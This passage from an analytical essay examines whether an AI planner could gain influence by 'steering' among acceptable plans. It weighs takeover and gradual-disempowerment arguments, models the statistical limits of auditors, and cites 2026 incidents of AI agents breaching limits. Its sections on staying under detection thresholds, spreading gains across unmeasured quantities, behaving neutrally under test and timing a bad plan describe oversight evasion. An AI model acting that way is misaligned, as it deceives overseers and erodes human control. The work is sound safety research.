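Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile side effect of a training method called LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. The effect was strongest with a moderate number of added weights and disappeared when they trained all the model's weights. They could not check this for OpenAI's models, in which Cloud and colleagues had found strong and consistent transfer, because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

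Other experiments suggest that transfer is less fragile than this. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports that transfer persists between models that differ in their starting weights, training data, size and architecture, although its strength can change a lot when the teacher and student swap roles. In *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026), preferences passed between models that process both images and text through an unrelated task with pictures and numbers. The transfer was stronger with more of the teacher's data. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) describes earlier work by Draganov and colleagues in which examples of concise writing carried a bias from one family of models to another. None of the defences they tried reliably detected the bias in the data.

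These results matter for two of the premises because developers often train new models on the output of older ones. A planner's lean could outlast the planner and spread to others that are supposed to compete with it. A region that replaced its planner every two years might still get planners with the same preferences.

However, these experiments are far removed from planning. The researchers planted the preferences deliberately, and a model that names the wolf as its favourite animal may not choose a plan that protects wolves, let alone do so in a thousand reviews. The strong dependence on instructions could count for or against the premise. A lean that changes with the wording of each task would largely cancel out. But an organisation might well give its planner the same standing instructions for every task, and the students' preferences were most consistent under those conditions.

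### How much influence one acceptable plan can add

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gave the closest early statement of the takeover argument in a 2019 essay, *What failure looks like*. In its second part, he argues that training could keep influence-seeking systems along with the ones people intended, because training keeps systems that perform well and performing well is a good way to gain influence. He says he doesn't know how often this would happen. Many different goals would lead a system to seek influence, which makes it more likely. But developers improve systems gradually, and might get one that does roughly the right thing before any system is sophisticated enough to perform well just to gain influence.

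In Christiano's account, influence-seeking systems at first gain influence mainly by being useful and looking harmless. They make money for their owners and recommend policies that seem reasonable, so that more people will consult them. Each recommendation could be an acceptable plan.

But a planner can also gain influence by being useful, whether or not it steers. Suppose that planning the grid well earns the planner 20 further tasks whichever plan it proposes. Each of the ten plans also creates between zero and two extra tasks, one on average, because a more automated grid needs more planning. Choosing at random would give the planner 21 tasks on average, and proposing plan 10 gives it 22, so steering accounts for one task. Nearly all of its new influence comes from having done the job, and a planner with no goals of its own would have gained that too.

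The spread may also be small because people can give planners tasks with fixed limits. Drexler argues that finishing an assignment on time and within budget isn't an open-ended objective and gives an AI system no particular reason to accumulate resources. This reduces the concern about the planner's motives, but a task with fixed limits can still have lasting effects. For example, the region could close its control room on schedule and under budget, and still be without one ten years later.

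It seems likely that acceptable plans differ in how much influence they give a planner, and that the difference is modest in most single tasks. It would be larger for decisions about who makes later decisions, such as which office reviews the planner's work or how long the region must keep using the planner. A few of these decisions might give the planner more influence than hundreds of contracts for pumps and cables.

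Christiano's scenario depends on more than steering. It later includes automated companies that run off with the money and military leaders who find that nobody carries out their orders. The essay mentions that influence-seeking systems could bring about a "bloodless revolution" by operating legally, but it doesn't work out how far legal and fully disclosed proposals would take them.

### Whether the gains last

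A planner can lose its gains when contracts expire, staff retrain or voters change policies. If 1 per cent of its accumulated gains disappears between decisions, the total levels off at the gain per decision divided by the rate of loss, which is 1.54σ/0.01, or 154σ, a tenth of the benchmark. If 5 per cent disappears, the total levels off at about 31σ.

The rate of loss matters even more when gains compound. A position that grows by 2 per cent with each decision and then loses 1 per cent is about 7 times its original size after 200 decisions. If it loses 3 per cent each time, it shrinks to about 12 per cent of its original size. The takeover argument therefore holds only if the planner's influence grows faster than people reverse it, until they no longer can.

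Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, give the most detailed argument that reversal would get harder. They argue that economies, cultures and states have served people fairly well partly because these systems could not run without people. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national output goes to labour, and consumer spending is about 70 per cent of output. People earn money by working and shape what the economy produces by spending it. If AI systems do most of the work, people lose much of that influence unless they have another source of income.

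States similarly depend on citizens for taxes, and on human officials and soldiers who can refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues compare an automated state to one funded by oil revenue, which has less need to listen to its citizens. In culture, AI systems could come to write, select and interpret most of what people read and watch. Some of that output then becomes training data for later systems.

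They also explain why a loss in one of these areas could spread to the others. A company that profits from AI can lobby for looser rules and pay for advertising that makes people more comfortable with AI, much as the tobacco industry used its money to influence policy and culture. Attempts to correct one loss can cause another. If the state supports everyone whose job disappears, people have an income again, but they depend on a government that no longer needs their taxes.

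Some of these changes would be hard to reverse even early on. Once firms and workers expect AI to take over a skill, they have less reason to invest in learning it, which makes that takeover more likely. In the grid example, engineers might stop training for control-room work years before the region closes the room. The company that maintains the grid could also use its income to argue that local control is unnecessary. If the region agreed, more plans like plan 10 would be acceptable for later tasks, and even a random choice among acceptable plans would give up more control.

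In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues say explicitly that people could lose their influence without any deliberate scheme by AI systems, because companies, governments and individuals follow their own incentives. Their work therefore supports the claim that small changes can lead to a lasting loss of control, but it is not evidence that a planner would want to push people toward one.

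Their work also makes it harder to blame steering for the loss of control, because people who follow ordinary incentives would give up control even if the planner chose at random among acceptable plans. Steering could still speed up the loss or change who benefits from it. If it raised the growth of AI systems' influence from 1 to 2 per cent per decision, that influence would double in about 35 decisions instead of 70, and people would have half as long to react.

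One reply to the whole account is that people could ask AI advisers where events are leading. Shareholders and officials usually want to keep their power, so they would have a selfish reason to ask. If a capable adviser told the region that the next contract would leave it unable to refuse the one after, the region could decide on its own to turn the contract down, as long as it could manage without it.

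This is a strong reply if people have advisers they can trust. It is weaker if the adviser shares the planner's goals, and the experiments on transmitted preferences give some reason to worry about an adviser trained on the planner's output. Even an honest adviser may not be enough. Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies with strict human oversight would lose business to those without it, and that the more a restriction costs, the stronger the incentive to evade it. A region might understand exactly where events were leading and still sign, because its neighbours had signed and had cheaper electricity.

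The advice is also more useful early than late. In an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety research, Christiano described a world in which AI systems have together become much more powerful than humans. He said that humans eventually cannot roll back the changes because almost all of the "people" doing anything in the world, including the AI systems, don't want them to. An adviser could still describe the situation accurately at that point, but nobody could act on the advice.

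### What reviewers would notice

How much a planner can gain unnoticed depends on what reviewers measure and what they know about normal results. Suppose the region records how much each approved plan pays a certain supplier, and knows the average and standard deviation σ that random choice would produce. Over n independent decisions, the standard error of the average is σ/√n. If auditors investigate any average more than two standard errors above normal, the planner must keep its average gain below 2σ/√n to avoid an investigation. Over 1,000 decisions, that limit is about 0.063σ per decision, or 63σ in total.

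| Decisions | Largest unnoticed lean per decision | Largest unnoticed total | Total from always proposing the favourite of ten plans | Share the planner can take unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.63σ | 6.3σ | 15.4σ | 41% |
| 100 | 0.20σ | 20σ | 154σ | 13% |
| 1,000 | 0.063σ | 63σ | 1,539σ | 4% |
| 10,000 | 0.020σ | 200σ | 15,388σ | 1.3% |

The total a planner can gain without being noticed grows only with the square root of the number of decisions, so it shrinks as a share of what the planner could otherwise have gained. A planner that always proposed its favourite would probably stand out within ten decisions, after gaining about 15σ. In the earlier example, each building project pays a supplier 10 million dollars, with a standard deviation of 50,000. Over 1,000 projects, an unnoticed gain of 63σ comes to about 3.2 million dollars, or 0.03 per cent of the 10 billion dollars the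 supplier receives. That seems too little for anyone to take over a region.

A planner can gain more without being caught if its gains come in many forms. Suppose it benefits equally from 100 independent quantities, such as payments to particular firms, data collected and hours of automated operation. If it always proposes its favourite of ten plans, each quantity shifts by only about 0.15σ per decision. Auditors who test each quantity separately will notice any shift above 0.063σ, so the planner can take about 41 per cent of its full gain undetected. Auditors who add the quantities together can reduce this to 4 per cent, but they have to know which quantities benefit the planner, and in which direction.

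The auditors also have to allow for honest leans. A planner that serves the reviewer perfectly doesn't choose at random, because it looks for the best plan. If the quality of plans has a correlation of 0.1 with how automated they are, always proposing the best of ten for the reviewer increases automation by about 154σ over 1,000 decisions. That is nearly five standard errors, so auditors who compared the results with random choice would investigate an honest planner. A misaligned planner could also claim that it chose more automated plans because they were better, and the auditors would have to work out how much of its lean this explained.

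If nobody knows the normal range, the limit is much looser. A region that has used the same planner from the start may take the planner's average choice to be normal. Comparing this year's plans with last year's would show a change in the lean but not a constant lean. If the region's estimate of the normal average could be wrong by 0.5σ, it can't rule out a lean of that size, which adds up to 500σ over 1,000 decisions.

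The region could estimate the normal average by sampling other acceptable plans. Suppose it obtains one, drawn at random from the acceptable set, for each of 100 of the 1,000 decisions. The uncertainty in the comparison is then about 0.105σ, and the largest lean that would go unnoticed is about 0.21σ per decision, or 210σ in total. That is about 14 per cent of what the planner could gain without any audit. But the sampled plans have to come from someone who doesn't share the planner's lean, or the estimated average will include it.

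If nobody measures the quantity, no statistical test can limit the lean, and the planner could take the full 1,539σ. Christiano's essay gives a reason to expect that some of the most important quantities will go unmeasured. He contrasts goals that are easy to measure, such as wealth on paper, with the ones people actually care about, such as real control over resources. A region can count outages much more easily than it can measure its ability to refuse a contract. It could still approximate that measurement, for example by having its staff run the grid without outside help for a few days each year.

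Kulveit and colleagues suggest metrics for whole societies, including the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, the share of popular content that people create, and the complexity of legislation as a sign of whether people can understand it. They note that many of these systems have no external reference point. A country might record that AI systems made 30 per cent of its companies' major decisions but not know what the figure would have been if no planner had steered.

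Christiano also doubts that people would agree on what they were seeing. He expects many people to get richer for a while, and informed observers to be unsure whether things are going well. He adds that suppressing influence-seeking systems requires understanding more than those systems do, and that this work would eventually need to be automated, so the auditing systems could become influence-seeking too.

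Noticing a lean doesn't correct it either. A region can choose another plan or another planner if it finds the lean while its own crews can still run the grid, but after the crews have gone it may have no acceptable alternative. Christiano expects that some states might slow down and then fall behind economically and militarily. The region's best chance is therefore to start measuring before it approves plans that would be hard to reverse. At that stage, however, it has few decisions to learn from and can detect only a large lean.

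## How residual steering compares with deceptive and harmful plans

A region has a limited number of engineers to review plans, so checking for bias in the planner's choices leaves them less time to look for hidden flaws. Which check does more good depends on how often review misses an outright bad plan and how much harm such a plan does.

### A break-even miss rate

Measure all costs in units of one project's value, and suppose that steering costs the region s per decision on average, compared with random choice. The planner tries an outright bad plan in a share b of its decisions, review misses a share m of those, and each miss costs H. If catching a bad plan costs nothing, bad plans cost bmH per decision, so steering is the larger loss when

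m < s/(bH).

With s = 0.02 and b = 0.1, the break-even miss rate is 2 per cent if a missed bad plan loses as much value as 10 projects provide. If it loses as much as 10,000 projects provide, the rate is 0.002 per cent, so steering is the larger loss only if reviewers miss fewer than one bad plan in 50,000. The table keeps s at 0.02 and varies the other two inputs.

| How often the planner tries a bad plan | Break-even miss rate if a miss costs 10 projects | If it costs 100 | If it costs 10,000 |
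|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of decisions | 2% | 0.2% | 0.002% |
| 1% of decisions | 20% | 2% | 0.02% |
| 0.1% of decisions | Steering always costs more | 20% | 0.2% |

The value of s is the easiest to defend. In the earlier example with ten candidates and a well-chosen minimum, a planner that always proposes the worst passing plan leaves the reviewer about 5 per cent worse off than a random choice among the passing plans would. A planner with unrelated goals leaves the reviewer no worse off than a random choice. A loss of 2 per cent is therefore a reasonable estimate for a moderately hostile planner, but it covers only the things the reviewer scores.

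Reviewers can estimate m by slipping bad test plans in among the real ones and counting how many they miss. To be 95 per cent confident that the miss rate is below 2 per cent, they would have to catch about 150 test plans without missing any. For 0.002 per cent, they would need about 150,000. A capable planner's bad plans would also probably be harder to catch than ones that people wrote for a test. The comparison is therefore reasonably firm for moderate harms and mostly guesswork for catastrophes, though nobody has a good estimate of b for either.

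The model also treats s as constant. If the five premises of the takeover argument hold, steering can end in the same loss of control as the worst bad plan. Suppose the harm from that outcome equals the loss of 10,000 projects, and steering over 1,000 decisions raises its probability by one percentage point. This adds 0.1 to the expected harm per decision, five times the original s, and raises the break-even miss rate from 0.002 to 0.012 per cent. But with b at 0.1, a miss rate of 0.01 per cent would also raise the probability of losing control by about one percentage point over the same 1,000 decisions. The ranking then depends on which of two very small probabilities is larger, and nobody has measured either.

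Steering can also make bad plans more dangerous. A planner that drafts the review office's budget could favour acceptable budgets that leave the office slightly short of engineers. If that shortage raised the miss rate from 1 to 3 per cent, with b at 0.1 and H at 10, the region would lose another 0.02 per decision. The model would count that loss under bad plans, although steering caused it.

### Reasons to rank steering second

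A planner that can get bad plans approved has more to gain than one that can't, because it can still propose any acceptable plan and can also propose the plans that review exists to stop. How much it gains on average from trying a bad plan also depends on how likely that plan is to be approved. If a bad plan is worth 20 steered choices to the planner but is approved only 2 per cent of the time, trying it is worth 0.4 of a steered choice on average, before counting any penalty for being caught.

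A bad plan can also do immediate, irreversible harm. In an essay on controlling the motivations of AI systems, Carlsmith points out that after a full-scale loss of control, people can't say "oops" and try again. The firmest part of the comparison is that, by definition, no single acceptable plan can directly cause a disaster that the reviewer would refuse. Acceptable plans can still be irreversible. A region might knowingly approve flooding any one of three valleys for a reservoir, and if a planner steers the region to a particular valley, the planner's gain is permanent.

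The remaining argument is that people have time to correct harm that happens slowly. They also have time to run experiments. Carlsmith's central worry is that people can't safely test whether an AI system would reject a catastrophic option, because a real test would have to offer it one. Testing for steering is much safer. People could ask a planner for plans for a thousand invented regions, each with several acceptable plans, and count how often it favours dependence on AI. Carlsmith notes that researchers can test AI systems on a huge variety of safe inputs, often at computer speed, which they could never do with human subjects.

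A planner that recognises the test could choose neutrally until it is over. Time also helps less if each correction uses more resources than it recovers. Suppose reopening a decision takes resources worth half a project and recovers 0.02 of a project. After 25 decisions, the region has lost half a project to steering, but undoing them all would take resources worth 12.5 projects. The region would do better to replace the planner or change its instructions, which would limit later losses but not recover earlier ones.

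### Reasons to take steering seriously

Better review removes bad plans but can leave steering unchanged. With b at 0.1 and H at 10, a miss rate of 4 per cent means bad plans cause a loss of 0.04 per decision, twice the loss from steering. If the region cuts the miss rate to 0.5 per cent, the loss from bad plans falls to 0.005, and steering accounts for four-fifths of the remaining loss. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without acting in it and could serve as a guardrail against AI agents. A guardrail that blocked every harmful plan would still allow all ten power grid plans.

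Some changes to review could reduce steering, however. The region could score local control as well as cost, or draw at random from several plans that pass. A random draw loses little value when the plans are nearly equal, as the grid plans are, but the planner still decides which plans are in the draw. Getting rival plans from an independent planner would cost more. If that costs 1 per cent of the project's value and steering reduces the value by 2 per cent, it is worth paying for only if it removes more than half of the steering. Checking for bad plans is probably more expensive in general, since experts have to go through every plan in detail, but nobody seems to have compared the costs.

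Steering is also concerning because it involves no single act to catch. A reviewer who finds a hidden flaw in a bad plan can show it to others, but a lean appears only when the proposed plans are compared with ones the planner didn't propose. Carlsmith expects many typical rogue acts, such as sabotage or an AI system copying itself to outside computers, to flagrantly contradict most reasonable instructions. Proposing plan 10 doesn't contradict any instruction unless the region has written one about it.

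But an act that reviewers could catch may still go unnoticed for a long time. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not discover or disclose two incidents it called "critical" until months later. Steering is also easier to review in one way, because reviewers don't have to prove intent. A region that sees its plans becoming more dependent on AI can require more local control without first deciding why the planner prefers plans with less of it.

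A cautious planner may also prefer steering because it carries little risk of exposure. Suppose each steered choice is worth 1 to the planner, review misses 2 per cent of bad plans, and the region replaces any planner it catches. With 1,000 decisions left, the planner can get 1,000 by steering through all of them. If it tries a bad plan worth G first, it has a 2 per cent chance of getting G and keeping the other 999 decisions, and otherwise gets nothing. It should try only if

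0.02(G + 999) > 1,000,

which means that G must exceed about 49,000. With ten decisions left, G must exceed 491, and on the last decision only 50. Such a planner would steer for most of its working life and become more dangerous towards the end. If the region merely rejected bad plans and kept the planner, the figure would be 50 throughout.

This argument assumes a patient planner and a limited prize. If the prize is control of everything, even a 2 per cent chance of getting it may be worth taking on the first day. Punishing the planner in training could also teach it to hide bad plans better instead of switching to acceptable ones. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) warn that supervisors who penalise misbehaviour may not be able to tell whether a system has improved or has learned what they fail to notice. Their 2025 update adds experiments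 by Wen and colleagues, in which more training on human feedback made language models better at convincing people that false answers were correct. This deception gives some reason to doubt that planners under pressure will settle for steering.

### Why the incidents of 2026 could not reveal steering

Most of the incidents that AI companies disclosed in 2026 were open breaches of set limits. In July, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's August technical report, quoted in Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, called the break-in an unintended by-product of the models' attempts to solve cybersecurity evaluations. A few incidents were partly covert. In November, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, although it never ran them.

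People investigate when a system crosses a set limit. A planner that proposes plan 10 crosses none, so the incident record would probably look the same whether no planner had steered or every planner had. Even a full log of a planner's actions wouldn't necessarily show which other acceptable plans it could have proposed. Cybersecurity evaluations are also poorly suited to detecting steering, because they test whether a system can reach a set target, while steering requires a choice among several results that the reviewer would accept.

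We can't get values for b and m from the record of incidents either. It omits bad acts that nobody found, and we don't know how many decisions the systems made, which we would need to calculate a rate. The record does show that some AI systems take unauthorised actions that their developers didn't intend, so b is not zero for AI agents in general. We can still only guess how often a planner would attempt something similar in a written proposal.

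### Whether people can check the plans that matter

Yudkowsky rejects the comparison because he thinks people can't identify the acceptable plans in the cases that matter most. In *AGI Ruin*, MIRI's edited version of his 2022 essay, he argues that an AI system smarter than its reviewers will consider options they never would, and that its plans will work in ways they don't understand. Someone from the thirteenth century, he says, could study every part of an air conditioner's design and still not see why the air comes out cold. He says that an AI system whose plans in some domain people could fully check in advance would be much weaker than humans in that domain.

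His main concern is a "pivotal act", something drastic enough to stop anyone else from building an AI system that destroys the world. He argues that no plan for such an act is both powerful enough to work and simple enough for people to check. A second AI checker doesn't reassure him, because a sufficiently advanced planner could offer it a share of the gains for its approval.

In the break-even model, his claim amounts to setting m close to 1 for the most important plans. With b at 0.1 and H at 10,000, the loss from bad plans would then be nearly 1,000 projects per decision, and a steering loss of 0.02 would be negligible by comparison.

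How far this applies depends on the task. Yudkowsky himself accepts that some work is easier to check. In a 2021 conversation, he told the AI researcher Richard Ngo that if a machine-readable proof of a theorem could save the world, he would immediately turn to building an AI system to find one. A computer can check such a proof without any information about how the system found it.

*What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* argues that most workable plans for curing cancer are dangerous. One commenter, evidently Ngo, applied this argument to other tasks, from beating a chess grandmaster to taking over the galaxy. The argument clearly fails for chess, and he was willing to suppose that it works for the galaxy, but nothing in it shows whether it works for curing cancer. Another commenter guessed that a task's safety depends mostly on how easy it is and how isolated it is from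 the real world.

Although rebuilding a power grid is not isolated from the real world, engineers have done it without AI, know a lot about how grids fail, and can try a plan in one district first. For tasks like this, it makes sense to ask how much a planner gains by choosing among acceptable plans. Yudkowsky's objection is much stronger for a plan that depends on science no human understands, and there reviewers should worry about m before s.

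### Whether acting on its plans makes a planner as dangerous as an agent

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that people could build powerful AI systems as tools rather than as *agents*, which carry out their own plans. His example was Google Maps, which works out a route and leaves the driver to use or ignore it. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* argues that a program that only calculates and displays the best action doesn't "want" anything, and that there is no reason to expect the display to be deceptive. If he is right, a well-built planner has no goals to steer towards either.

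Yudkowsky answered in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* that such a program still needs a rule for deciding what to display, and that an innocent-sounding rule can go badly wrong. For example, a rule might reward the system when the user's beliefs about the consequences turn out to be accurate. The system could then score well by displaying a report that makes the user give up hope and so brings about the outcome it predicted.

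His reply also suggests how a planner could favour some plans without wanting anything. No planner can examine every plan for a hard problem, so its answer depends partly on which plans its search finds easily. Some route-finding programs deliberately accept a slightly longer route to save computing time, and the route they return depends on how they search. A grid planner might favour automated grids because they are easier for it to design. The region would lose as much from this habit as from a deliberate preference of the same size, but the habit wouldn't adapt to attempts to correct it.

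When Ngo raised the case of a system that only writes plans for humans to read, Yudkowsky asked where the safety was supposed to come from. He saw no obvious difference between an AI system that sends a DNA sequence straight to a laboratory and one whose users retype the sequence into an email. He conceded that a planner that cared only about hypothetical situations would be noticeably less dangerous, though still dangerous. But he doubted training would reliably produce one, and thought it would become dangerous again as soon as someone gave it the real world as its hypothetical.

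Ngo then asked whether training could produce planners that spend 99 per cent of their time on the task and 1 per cent on manipulating the people who will carry out the plan. Yudkowsky replied that 1 per cent would be lethal in a system designing molecular machines. For a power grid, 1 per cent might not be enough to deceive good engineers. But it would be plenty for steering, because a planner that already has ten acceptable plans needs hardly any effort to pick the one it prefers.

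In 2012 Yudkowsky wrote that he hadn't made much progress on saying precisely what people gain by approving an AI system's suggestions. For a single decision, approval protects them from plans they would refuse. But if a region would build any of ten grids that its AI planner could propose, the planner has the same influence over the result as an agent that could build any of those ten and nothing else.

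### Whether carelessness matters more than either

In the comments on *How to safely use an optimizer*, gwern argues that steering and bad plans both matter less than what planners leave out and what people fail to check. gwern's main example is the missing database password. Fischer, the post's author, doubted that either of them would have connected the Oracle to the internet. gwern replied that people would probably once have said the same about language models, and had since connected them. gwern thinks people do face a superintelligent adversary, made up of "all of the incentives and factions of humanity".

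Another commenter added the example of giving James Watt, the steam-engine pioneer, a nuclear power plant without mentioning radioactivity. Even if every part of the design were sound, Watt would be in danger because he wouldn't know what to ask.

The break-even model can include omissions. Suppose one plan in five lacks an important safeguard, reviewers miss a tenth of these gaps, and each missed gap causes a loss as large as one project. The expected loss from omissions is then 0.02 projects per decision, the same as from steering. But an aligned planner can also omit safeguards, whereas only a misaligned one would steer for its own ends. If the chance that the planner is misaligned is one in ten, the expected loss from steering falls to 0.002 while the loss from omissions stays at 0.02. The expected loss from deliberately bad plans also falls to a tenth, so its ratio to the loss from steering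 doesn't change.

Some of the 2026 incidents support gwern's emphasis on carelessness. TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed* describes cases in which models had been told they were in a simulation, but configuration errors had left a route to the internet open. Better containment would have helped in those cases whatever the models' goals were.

Fischer agreed that his method for getting safe plans doesn't solve the problem of careless or competing users. He thought it could help if people acted together, or if the first group to build a very powerful system had enough time to be careful. Neutral and misaligned planners also respond differently to new requirements. Once the region requires secure passwords, a neutral planner has no reason to look for another way to leave the database open, but a misaligned planner that wants it open will look for one. If every remaining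 way would fail review, the misaligned planner can still choose whichever acceptable database suits it best.
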